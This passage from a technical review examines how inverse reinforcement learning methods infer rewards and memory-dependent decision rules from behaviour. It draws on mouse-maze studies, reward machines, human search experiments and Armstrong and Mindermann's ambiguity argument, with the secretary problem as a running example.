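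Murjani and Patel also give a procedure for checking in advance whether data can separate two models. It follows both automata through every pair of states that the data-collecting policy can reach. At each pair, it checks whether the two automata give different probabilities for some observation after an action available to the policy. If no pair differs in this way, more data of the same kind won't help. If one does, the path to it describes the experiment that would separate the models. The procedure took 4.65 seconds to check about a million pairs. In three of the four test environments, the original policy could never have separated the models, and adding the missing experiment separated them each time. Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the check needs a tolerance when it uses them. It stays reliable as long as the estimation error is below a quarter of the smallest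 real difference.

Their theorem is about how an environment works, whereas IRL is about how an agent chooses. But the proof only cancels two equal likelihoods, so it also applies to two hypotheses about an agent. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an employer uses a cutoff of 5 or a count rule with l = 4, and every record ends after the fourth applicant. The employer rejects all four applicants under either rule, so no number of these records would change the odds. If the records also included a fifth applicant and that applicant were a candidate, an employer using the cutoff would always accept, while one using the count rule would accept only if all four earlier applicants were candidates. The two rules would therefore lead to different decisions on the fifth applicant in about 19% of searches.

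### Goals that switch

Other methods learn the memory and the reward together. Ke and colleagues' SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning) models a long recording of an animal as a series of episodes, each with its own goal.

At every step, the animal is in one of a few hidden modes z, such as looking for water or heading home. Each mode has its own reward function. The mode can change after a step, with a probability P(z′ | z, s) that depends on the current mode and the animal's location. For example, a mouse looking for water might be likely to change modes at the water port and unlikely to change elsewhere. Within a mode, the reward and the policy depend on the last L locations.

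SWIRL fits its model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden modes and improving the model. The expectation step solves for each mode's Q-values under its current reward, using the smoothed maximum of maximum-entropy IRL, and turns them into action probabilities. It then passes forwards and backwards through each trajectory to calculate how probable each mode was at each step. The maximisation step adjusts the rewards and switching probabilities to make the recorded actions more probable, weighting each step by these mode probabilities. SWIRL computes each mode's Q-values as if that mode lasted forever, so a simulated mouse on its way home does not plan for becoming thirsty later.

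Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on 200 simulated trajectories of 500 steps on a 5-by-5 grid. The simulated animal alternated between a home goal and a water goal, and the water goal rewarded arriving at the port or leaving it, but not staying there. They compared four versions of the method, with L = 1 or L = 2 and with or without location-dependent switching. Only the version with L = 2 and location-dependent switching recovered the rewards accurately. Location-dependent switching alone was enough to reliably identify which goal the animal was pursuing at each moment.

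They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in the 127-node labyrinth, cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. The model with three modes and L = 2 found a water mode, a home mode and an exploring mode, and it predicted held-out trajectories better than the versions without history. In the water mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for arriving at the water port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. The port gave no more water for a while after each drink, so the reward for leaving probably reflects this delay more than the mouse's preferences.

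Windows of three and four locations predicted the mice's behaviour even better. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse that doesn't know the whole maze relies on a longer history. A longer window may also roughly indicate the time since the last drink.

In a third dataset, adding history made predictions on held-out data worse. The dataset contained 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, each reduced to a sequence of 300 short actions of nine kinds, such as grooming or sniffing. Ke and colleagues conclude that these sequences have no long-term dependence on the past. But they note that they had merged repeated actions and dropped rare ones, so the previous entry in a sequence could be from a moment ago or from much earlier. Moving from L = 1 to L = 2 also raises the number of rewards per mode from 81 to 729, which makes overfitting more likely. The worse predictions therefore don't prove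 that the mice had no memory.

SWIRL takes much longer to run as the window grows. In the worst case, the time needed to compute the Q-values is proportional to |S|^(2L), so in the labyrinth each location added to the window multiplies that time by 127², or 16,129.

Sheng and colleagues replace the window with a recurrent neural network, so the observer no longer has to choose L. The network processes the trajectory one step at a time and updates an internal summary of it. At each step, it assigns a weight to each of several goals, and each goal has an ordinary reward on the current state and action. On the labyrinth data, their model, PRISM, reached an average log-probability of −0.65 per step on held-out trajectories, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2 and −0.87 for a version of PRISM with a single goal. These averages correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42 for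 the mouse's actual move.

However, the comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. According to the paper, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step, so the weights on the goals can depend on the move the model is supposed to predict. A better test is the simulated agent that gives up on its goal after running into a barrier several times, because its true memory is known. PRISM's weights followed the hidden counter and switched sharply after repeated encounters, but an earlier model in which goals switch without any memory of the encounters had nearly as high a log-likelihood. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the smallest value error for both of the agent's goals, but their table gives a single-reward method a smaller error for the original goal (2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM).

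### Bayesian inference of a reward machine

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extends the Bayesian formula to reward machines. Each observation now consists of the state, the action, and the sequence of events the expert had seen by then. The observer runs each proposed machine on these events to find the node it would have reached. The state and the node together form a state of an ordinary MDP, so the observer can compute Q-values and score each action by Boltzmann choice as before.

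Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing to search for a single best machine. They don't average samples, as Ramachandran and Amir did with reward functions, because averaging two machines with different tables of next nodes has no clear meaning. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts worse machines, but less often as a "temperature" falls. Changing one table entry at a time left the search stuck, so in each proposal every entry has some probability of changing. This probability starts at one half and later falls until about one or two entries change at a time. The prior favours simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the node unchanged.

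The experiments test the method on three grid tasks. In the first, the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off with a towel first. In the second, it brings coffee to an office. In the third, one of two coffee machines makes stronger coffee, which earns twice the reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
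|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Coffee of two strengths | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can do better than the expert because the simulated expert makes random mistakes, while the learner fully optimises the inferred reward. These scores show that the inferred machines led to good behaviour, but not that they matched the true ones. The method requires the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance, and the demonstrations contain 10,000 to 30,000 steps.

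The final choice of machine also isn't the most probable one under the stated model. Topper and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the temperature but leave the prior unchanged, to keep so much data from outweighing the prior. The lowest temperatures were 200, 300 and 50 in the three tasks, so each observed decision counted for between one fiftieth and one three-hundredth of its normal weight.

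Topper and colleagues report no head-to-head results against an existing method, although their abstract says that theirs compares favourably with it. The existing method, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published in 2017, infers a yes-or-no specification of the task from behaviour alone. It has to work out in advance, for every pair of specifications, whether one is a special case of the other. That was practical for the 930 specifications in the original study, but Topper and colleagues allow millions of machines. They estimate that comparing trillions of pairs would take weeks or months, so they didn't run the existing method. The clear advantages of their own method are that it can search a much larger space and represent rewards with more than two values.

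### Memory in the reward or in the choice rule

All of these methods explain a change in behaviour by a change in what the agent finds rewarding. That suits a robot on patrol, which gains something different by entering room B once it has been to room A. But an employer who uses a heuristic may want the same thing throughout and use the past only to decide when to act. The table shows what the methods could infer from enough data on an employer who follows the count rule with l = 2.

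| Method | Where the memory is | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| SWIRL, one mode, L = 2 | Reward on the last two positions | Hire a candidate only if the previous candidate wasn't the first applicant |
| SWIRL, two modes, L = 1 | Hidden mode | Avoid hiring at first, then want to hire |
| PRISM, two goals | Recurrent network | Avoid hiring at first, then want to hire |
| Reward machine | Node | Hire the third candidate or a later one |

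Each of these descriptions predicts the employer's decisions perfectly. With one mode and L = 2, SWIRL can identify the second candidate because the previous candidate was the first applicant. With two modes, it can represent the same rule by staying in the rejecting mode after position 1 and moving to the accepting mode after a rejection at any later position. None of the descriptions allows for an employer who wants the best applicant and counts candidates as a shortcut. They treat the habit of counting as a goal, as happens whenever the reward can depend on the enlarged state.

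The inferred structure of the memory can still be right. The negative examples of Shehab and colleagues require only that the agent's action probabilities depend on the state and on some finite memory that the observed states determine. The count-rule employer meets this condition, so with enough data the SAT solver can find nodes that track the necessary counts. The mistake comes in the second step, which assigns rewards to the nodes. An observer could stop after the first step, use the nodes to describe the employer's memory, and infer the reward with a separate model of how the employer decides.

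However, an optional condition in their method would rule out counting. For tasks such as patrolling, where it doesn't matter how long the robot stays in a room, the observer can require that if an event has just moved the machine to a new node, repeating that event doesn't move it again. A counter has to move on every repeat, so although the condition makes the search faster when the agent is a patrolling robot, it would exclude the right answer for this employer.

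Giving the employer a choice between pools could show whether they have the inferred goal. With l = 4, a reward machine would reward the employer for hiring the fifth candidate or a later one. At least five candidates appear in 62% of searches through 100 applicants and 90% of searches through 1,000, so an employer with this goal should prefer the larger pool. An employer who wants the best applicant in the pool, but always passes over four candidates and hires the fifth, gets the best applicant about 21% of the time with 100 applicants and 11% of the time with 1,000. If this employer knows these odds, they should prefer the smaller pool.

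### The past as a missing observation

An observer can also treat whatever the agent remembers as information missing from the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with a medical example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset doesn't include blood pressure, an observer using ordinary IRL concludes that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. As in a negative example, the sign of trouble is that identical recorded states lead to different actions.

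Benac and colleagues assume that the decision makers are close to optimal and ask for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make their actions look that way. In their method, the change enters through the reward. All trajectories share a reward r̄(x, a) for taking action a in recorded state x, and each trajectory n adds its own adjustment:

r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}.

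The sum runs over smooth bumps κ centred at points μ_k in the space of recorded states, and z_{n,k,a} is the height of bump k for action a in trajectory n. The adjustment can therefore make turning left near a junction more attractive in one trajectory and less attractive in another. The sum of the absolute heights, averaged over the trajectories, measures how much information may be missing.

The method first fits the shared reward with all heights at zero, so that it explains as much of the agent's behaviour as the recorded data can. It then freezes this reward, so that the heights explain only what the recorded data cannot, and fits the heights with a penalty that keeps them small. Their size is meaningful because they enter the reward directly. If the model also learned a multiplier for them, they could become arbitrarily small without changing the reward. The heights also depend on how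 random the model assumes the agent to be, so they are comparable only between fits that use the same setting.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real intensive care records. In the navigation tasks, the agent used a hidden variable to decide which way to turn at a junction. The accuracies below cover only actions near the junctions in the navigation tasks, but all actions in the other tests.

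| Task and recorded information | Accuracy with ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns in the same direction | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
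| Intensive care, all variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustments corresponds well to the amount of missing information. It is about the same in the two navigation tasks with one hidden left-or-right choice, and more than twice as large in the task with two such choices. In intensive care, adding variables that contain little information about the treatment hardly changes the size of the adjustments, while adding all the recorded variables reduces it by more than half.

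The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions it is scored on. In the intensive-care data, each patient's stay has 120 adjustable heights, one for each combination of 30 bumps and four possible treatments, although the penalty pushes many of them towards zero. Benac and colleagues compare their accuracy of about 90% with 50–60% for earlier methods, but predicting treatments without adjusting to each patient's record is much harder.

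The task with two turns in the same direction shows how missing information and memory can overlap. An observer needs information from outside the record to predict the first turn. The second turn always repeats the first, so an observer who takes the first into account can predict the second without knowing the hidden variable.

For the count-rule employer, the record contains everything that seems to be missing. If the state is just the position, the shared reward would make the employer look nearly indifferent at many positions, and each search would need its own adjustments to explain the employer's decisions there. The observer could then check whether the adjustments depend on the number of earlier candidates. With l = 2, the adjustment at position 4 would be towards rejecting in searches with one earlier candidate and towards accepting in searches with two.

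The method can't tell by itself whether an adjustment reflects memory. Large enough adjustments can make any sequence of actions look optimal, including careless ones, so their size measures missing information only if the agent is close to optimal. In the intensive-care data, an adjustment of 5.63 remains even when all the recorded variables are included. It could reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, their memory of how the patient responded to earlier treatments, or inconsistent decisions. An observer who suspects memory can add a summary of earlier treatments and responses to the recorded state and check whether the adjustments shrink.

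## Inferring the decision procedure and the reward together

An observer can also leave the reward on the original states and put the memory into a model of how the agent chooses. An employer who counts candidates may then want only the best applicant and use the count as a shortcut. This leaves two unknowns, the reward r and the rule the employer follows, and Bayes' rule handles them together:

p(rule, r | record) ∝ p(r) × p(rule | r) × p(record | rule).

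The last factor measures how well the rule predicts the observed decisions. The middle factor is the probability that an employer with reward r would use this rule, and the observer has to get it from somewhere other than the record.

### One search, three rules

Suppose there are ten applicants and the employer follows one of three rules, each equally probable at first: the cutoff rule with h = 4, the successive non-candidate rule with k = 2, or the candidate count rule with l = 2. In 5% of decisions, the employer mistakenly does the opposite of what the rule requires. The observer sees the employer reject candidates at positions 1, 3 and 4 and hire the one at position 7.

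| Decision | Cutoff, h = 4 | Successive, k = 2 | Count, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reject at 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reject at 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accept at 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.043 | 0.815 | 0.043 |
| Posterior | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Only the rejection at position 4 distinguishes the rules. It must be a slip under the cutoff and count rules, but the successive rule requires it because the third applicant was also a candidate.

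The result is less clear if the observer doesn't know h, k and l. Suppose each can take six values, from 2 to 7 for h and from 1 to 6 for k and l. The cutoff rule then has a probability of 55%, the successive rule 23% and the count rule 22%. The cutoff rule is ahead because three cutoffs fit the record perfectly, but only one value of k and one of l do. A second search, in which the same employer rejects the first applicant and hires the next candidate at position 4, raises the probability of the successive rule to 79%.

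We have not yet considered the reward. To do so, we return to the three rules with known parameters and suppose the employer has one of two goals, with equal odds. One goal is to hire the best of the ten applicants. The other is to hire any candidate, to avoid hiring someone worse than an applicant already rejected. The table shows how well each rule serves each goal if the employer makes no slips.

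| Rule | Chance of hiring the best | Chance of hiring a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, h = 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Successive, k = 2 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Count, l = 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

If the employer simply took over a predecessor's rule, the goal had no influence on the rule, so the odds between the goals stay at 1 to 1 however many searches the observer sees.

Suppose instead that the employer chose among the three rules by Boltzmann choice with β = 10, using the chances in the table as values. Then 32% of employers who want the best applicant would choose the successive rule, but only 13% of those who want any candidate would, so the search makes the odds 2 to 1 that the employer wants the best. If employers tend to choose the worse rules (β = −10), the same search makes the odds 1.7 to 1 that the employer wants any candidate.

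The inference also depends on which decision rules the observer considers. An employer who would be satisfied with any candidate could hire the first applicant. If the observer adds a rule that accepts every candidate and keeps β at 10, the odds that the employer wants the best candidate rise from 2:1 to about 24:1. The employer's decisions are the same in all these cases.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

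*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem arises for any agent whose rationality is unknown. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy and contains all of the agent's skills, biases and habits. Even an observer with the best possible data, complete knowledge of the agent's policy π, knows only that the pair satisfies p(R) = π.

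The observed policy π does not restrict the reward R, because a planner that returns π for every reward fits the data when paired with any R. Acting on a guess about R is therefore risky. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and describe three pairs that are simple but tell us nothing about what the agent wants:

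- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

These pairs are simple because they can be built from any pair that fits, including the true one. A few instructions added to a program for that pair apply its planner to its reward, which produces π. A few more turn π into any of the three pairs above. Each of the three is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the shortest pair that fits.

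An agent that minimises −R behaves identically to one that maximises R, and its description is about as long. More generally, every pair of a planner p and a reward R has a counterpart with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. Watching the agent in more environments can't distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. A second environment can, however, reduce the ambiguity due to shaping.

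The remaining premise is that the true pair is complex, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but present it as a conjecture. A realistic planner must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues for the other answer. A particular pair therefore contains information that isn't in the policy.

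The strength of the conclusion depends on c. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives prior odds of about 1,000 to 1, which could be enough to reject the reversed reward in practice. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and the agent gives no basis for choosing one. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, such as counting running time or limiting only the complexity of the reward, and find that similar uninformative pairs remain.

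The theorem assumes policies that depend only on the current state, but the state can include the whole history, so the argument also applies to the successive-rule employer. This employer may want the best applicant and choose a rule nearly as good as the cutoff, may want to avoid the best applicant and be bad at it, or may use this rule whatever the goal.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, compares the situation with physical theories that make identical predictions, and notes that any of them will do for prediction. The choice of reward does matter for helping the employer, because a recruiter who accepted the reversed reward would steer the best applicants away.

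### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Inferring a planner and a reward together requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone can't justify. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The most common assumption is that people are roughly good at getting what they want. This rules out an employer who wants to avoid the best applicant and keeps failing. It doesn't rule out the first two pairs in the list, because neither of those agents loses anything under its own reward. Defining the reward only on the original states rules out a reward for following the successive rule. To exclude the zero reward, the observer still has to assume that the employer cares how the search ends.

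Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested such assumptions on simulated agents. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments, and also either that it is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of those environments. The environments were 8,000 grids of 14 by 14 squares, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. A neural network served as the planner, turning a map and a reward into a policy.

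In the version with known rewards, the network learned the agent's way of planning from 7,000 maps, and the method then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In the version that assumed near-optimality, the network first learned to imitate optimal agents. The method then adjusted the network and the rewards together to match the observed policies.

Shah and colleagues measured success by planning optimally for the inferred reward and calculating how much true reward the plan earned. The table gives the average for 12 kinds of agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, each with and without random mistakes.

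| Assumption about the agent | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Known rewards on some maps | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal start, then joint learning | 86.4% |
| Joint learning without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Joint learning without the near-optimal start predicted an optimal agent's moves on new maps best, with 72% correct compared with 64% for the version with that start, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a method has correctly separated the reward from the planner.

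Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors of a neural planner outweigh the benefit of learning biases, but their figures are more mixed. An exact planner with a fixed assumption earned 98% of the maximum when the agent was optimal, about ten points more than the learned planners, but only 9% when the agent followed the Boltzmann rule. Its average over all 12 agents was 72%.

An observer can also ask the employer what they want. Suppose 90% of employers who want the best applicant say they do, and 20% of those who would take any candidate also say they want the best. The answer "the best" then multiplies the earlier odds of 2 to 1 by 4.5, giving 9 to 1. But this inference also needs an assumption about how goals lead to answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

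An observer could also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Inspecting her algorithm would let the observer see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. However, the observer would have to know what each part of the algorithm represents, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled computer code.

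### Why people stop searching too early

In a laboratory search task, the experimenter sets the payment and so knows at least part of the reward. People who stop too early to maximize that payment may dislike searching, which is part of their reward, or they may underestimate the later options, which is part of their decision procedure.

Under both explanations, the searcher has a lower standard for accepting an option. Suppose every option is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and the searcher receives the value of the option chosen. With one more option to come, an unbiased searcher accepts anything above 50, the average value of that next option. With two to come, the threshold is 62.5, which is what the searcher can expect from continuing and then using the threshold of 50. The table compares this searcher with one who dislikes examining each further option as much as losing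 5 points, and with one who has no such dislike but expects every future option to be 11 points worse than it will be.

| Options still to come | Unbiased | Cost of 5 per option | Expects options 11 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 |

The two biased searchers behave almost identically at the start. They differ by six points at the last decision, which many searches never reach. A helper should tell the pessimist the true odds but might do better to let the other searcher stop.

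van de Wouw, McKay and Furl (2024), in *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, compared these two explanations with a cutoff heuristic. They recruited 690 people in Britain for two pilots and three studies. Participants looked at prices for a smartphone contract one at a time, usually 12 in a search, and couldn't return to a rejected price. The prices came from 90 real offers. In most versions only the three best prices in a search counted, for example by earning 12, 8 or 4 pence.

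In those versions, participants looked at fewer prices than an optimal searcher would. The gap shrank or disappeared when participants were told to get the best price possible and the optimal searcher's reward depended on the value of the choice. Participants searched for about as long in both cases, but the optimal searcher stopped earlier when a fourth-best price was still worth something. In the third study, participants looked at more prices when there were 14 than when there were 10, but they looked at fewer than the optimal searcher only with 14.

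In the cutoff model, a person rejects a certain number of prices and then takes the next one that is the best so far. In the other two models, the person plans optimally except for a single bias, which is a penalty or reward for looking at another price in one model and a mistaken belief about the average price in the other. Each model also has a parameter for random choice. In most of the data, the mistaken-belief model fitted the most people best, usually with expectations that were too pessimistic, and the cutoff model mostly fitted worst. This held even for participants who had already seen and rated every price, so unfamiliarity with the market alone is unlikely to explain it.

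The evidence favoring pessimism over a cost of searching is weaker. In the third study, seven of the eight comparisons between the two models showed no clear difference in fit, and van de Wouw and colleagues accept that the cost model may be right for many participants. Each person completed only five to seven searches, which is little data for choosing between models with such similar thresholds. The researchers didn't fit a model with both biases, or either of the two rules that use earlier candidates. The cutoff rule also ignores the actual prices, which these participants could see, so we can't infer much about the standard secretary problem from its poor fit.

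*Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (Sin, Seon and colleagues, 2021) explains similar behaviour by what people value. About 20 participants in each group saw random numbers between 0 and 150 and earned the number they accepted. Each played up to 200 rounds, giving much more data per person than the smartphone study. In the first experiment, with up to five numbers per round, people searched too long. On average, they required a number about 8.5 points higher than an optimal player would.

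In the second experiment, the rounds had up to two, five or ten numbers. With one number still to come, the decision is the same in all three groups, and an optimal player accepts anything above 75. But the average thresholds were 79 for people who started with two numbers, 90 for those who started with five and 93.5 for those who started with ten. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

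Sin and colleagues explain this with a reference point ρ₀, roughly the number a person hopes for. The subjective value of a number v is

u(v) = (v − ρ₀)^a if v is at least ρ₀, and −(ρ₀ − v)^a otherwise.

The exponent a is usually below 1, so each additional point matters less as v moves away from the reference point. The person then plans optimally for u instead of the money. In the first experiment, the average estimates were 110.5 for ρ₀ and 0.62 for a. With one number left to draw, these averages give a threshold of about 88 instead of 75. Most numbers count as losses for a person with these values, and since a large loss feels only slightly worse than a moderate one, another draw is an attractive gamble.

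A player who valued money in the ordinary way but believed that the numbers averaged 88 would use the same threshold. Participants in the first experiment could have held such a belief, since they didn't know the maximum. In the second experiment they knew the whole distribution, so a mistaken belief is less plausible.

Sin and colleagues also tested the model on new data. They took the estimates from the group with five numbers, changed only the reference point in proportion to the expected payoff, and predicted thresholds of 78.5 and 92.6 for the other two groups, close to the observed 79.3 and 93.5. The predictions rely on the assumption, which Shah and colleagues also made, that people plan in the same way in similar tasks.

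People stopped too early only in the third experiment. Its 21 participants had to wait between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds before each choice, and their early thresholds fell below the optimum. A model with a penalty for waiting fitted best there, whereas the model without one fitted better in the first experiment. A short delay was therefore enough to make people stop too early instead of searching too long, so a general tendency to stop early can't explain both results.

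The participants seem to have made little use of earlier numbers in a round. The previous number had less than a tenth of the current number's influence on the choice. Sin and colleagues also checked whether mixing rounds with different thresholds could create the observed pattern, since rounds with a low threshold tend to end early. Such mixing can make memoryless choices look as if they follow a different rule, as with the pooled cutoffs in the secretary problem. In their simulations, mixing explained part of the pattern, but it predicted that people with more variable choices would lower their thresholds less during a round, and the data showed the opposite.

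### Modelling biases and limited planning

An observer who has several explanations for a bias can infer the bias and the preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an agent walking through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The agent may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may discount the future hyperbolically. A naïve agent that sets out for the café can give in to temptation when it passes a donut shop, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

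The unknowns are the agent's preferences, its beliefs, its type, how strongly it discounts, and how random its choices are. Evans and colleagues give each an independent uniform prior, compute the probability of the observed route for every combination on a grid of values, and apply Bayes' rule. For example, a detour past a closed noodle shop is evidence that the agent likes noodles if it probably thought the shop was open, but not if it knew the shop was closed.

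In one test, the agent took three walks, going to the café on the second and eating donuts on the other two. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as random. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error is seven points and the true figure could be below half. The experiment also compared the model with other people's judgements rather than with what a real agent wanted, so it tests whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, not whether those assumptions are correct.

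Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace a list of biases with a limit on how much an agent can compute. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The Boltzmann rule can't explain the switch to the blue star if the hard-to-find and easy-to-find routes to the orange star are equally long, because its probabilities depend on how good an action is and not on how hard it is to discover.

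Their model gives each agent a distribution over budgets b, such as the number of steps it looks ahead, and averages over them:

p(a | s) = Σ p(b | agent) × π(a | s, R, b).

The observer can score every budget up to ten steps by running only the ten-step search, because that search completes all the shorter ones along the way.

Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model was easy to beat here, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the new model assumes and guessing among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time. The method also matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on human data from chess and from a game in which one player describes a colour to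 another. In these data, the inferred budgets were related to players' skill and task difficulty.

The secretary problem would reveal little about such a budget. Suppose an employer looks ahead only to the next candidate. Accepting at position s finds the best applicant with probability s/N. Rejecting and then hiring the next candidate does so with probability

(s/N) × (1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1)).

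The employer therefore accepts as soon as the sum in brackets is at most 1, which is exactly the optimal cutoff. We therefore can't distinguish an employer who looks one candidate ahead from one who plans the entire search. A limit on looking ahead also doesn't explain why someone would count candidates or wait for a gap.

The framework in Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), *Inverse Decision Modeling*, can represent such memory. It divides the agent's procedure into a recognition policy, which updates an internal state after each observation, and a decision policy, which chooses an action from that state. For the count-rule employer, the recognition policy adds one to the count whenever a candidate appears, and the decision policy accepts a candidate once the count is high enough, while the reward can still depend only on who gets the job.

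To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Jarrett and colleagues have the analyst fix some parts of the model and estimate the rest. The estimate describes the behaviour relative to the fixed parts. If the analyst assumes an employer's goal is to hire the best applicant, the data can show how the employer falls short of it. If the analyst assumes perfect planning instead, the same data can only show that the employer has a different goal. In Jarrett and colleagues' worked example, the internal state is a possibly biased belief about the world, so an internal state that is only a count would need a different version of the model.

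### When a simple rule reveals more than good play

Suboptimal behaviour can make the reward easier to infer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still learning what they like. The person repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. A robot sees which arm the person asks for but not the rewards. It can pull a different arm instead, and the person then sees the reward.

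In a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, the person asks for the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches to a random other arm after a 0. A person who uses this history-dependent rule alone does badly in the long run, because even the best arm sometimes gives a 0 and the person then leaves it. But each choice reveals the previous reward. If the person asks for arms A, A, A, B and A, and the robot pulls them as asked, the first four rewards must have been 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the robot knows as much about them as the person does.

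Chan and colleagues prove that a robot helping such a person can therefore do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, they measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Win-stay-lose-shift with a robot's help had a regret of 3.5, close to the best player's 3.2 without help. Across 12 versions of the simulated strategies, regret with help was generally lower when the first five choices contained more information about the best arm.

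The advantage is much smaller when the observer only watches. Chan and colleagues measured how well an observer could infer the arms' reward probabilities from five choices, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no better than the prior.

| Strategy | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes an informed, nearly optimal player |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
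| Usually the best arm so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Already knows the arms, usually picks the best | – | 1.55 |

An observer learns only slightly more about the reward from a win-stay-lose-shift player than from a near-optimal learner, and learns the most from a player who already knows the arms' rewards. An observer who assumes the wrong strategy loses almost all of this information, and with one common strategy ends up worse off than before seeing any choices. A robot that had learned to help a near-optimal learner lowered a win-stay-lose-shift player's reward by 2.2, while one with the correct model raised it by 3.75. All these players were simulated, and Chan and colleagues see research on how people learn as the next step.

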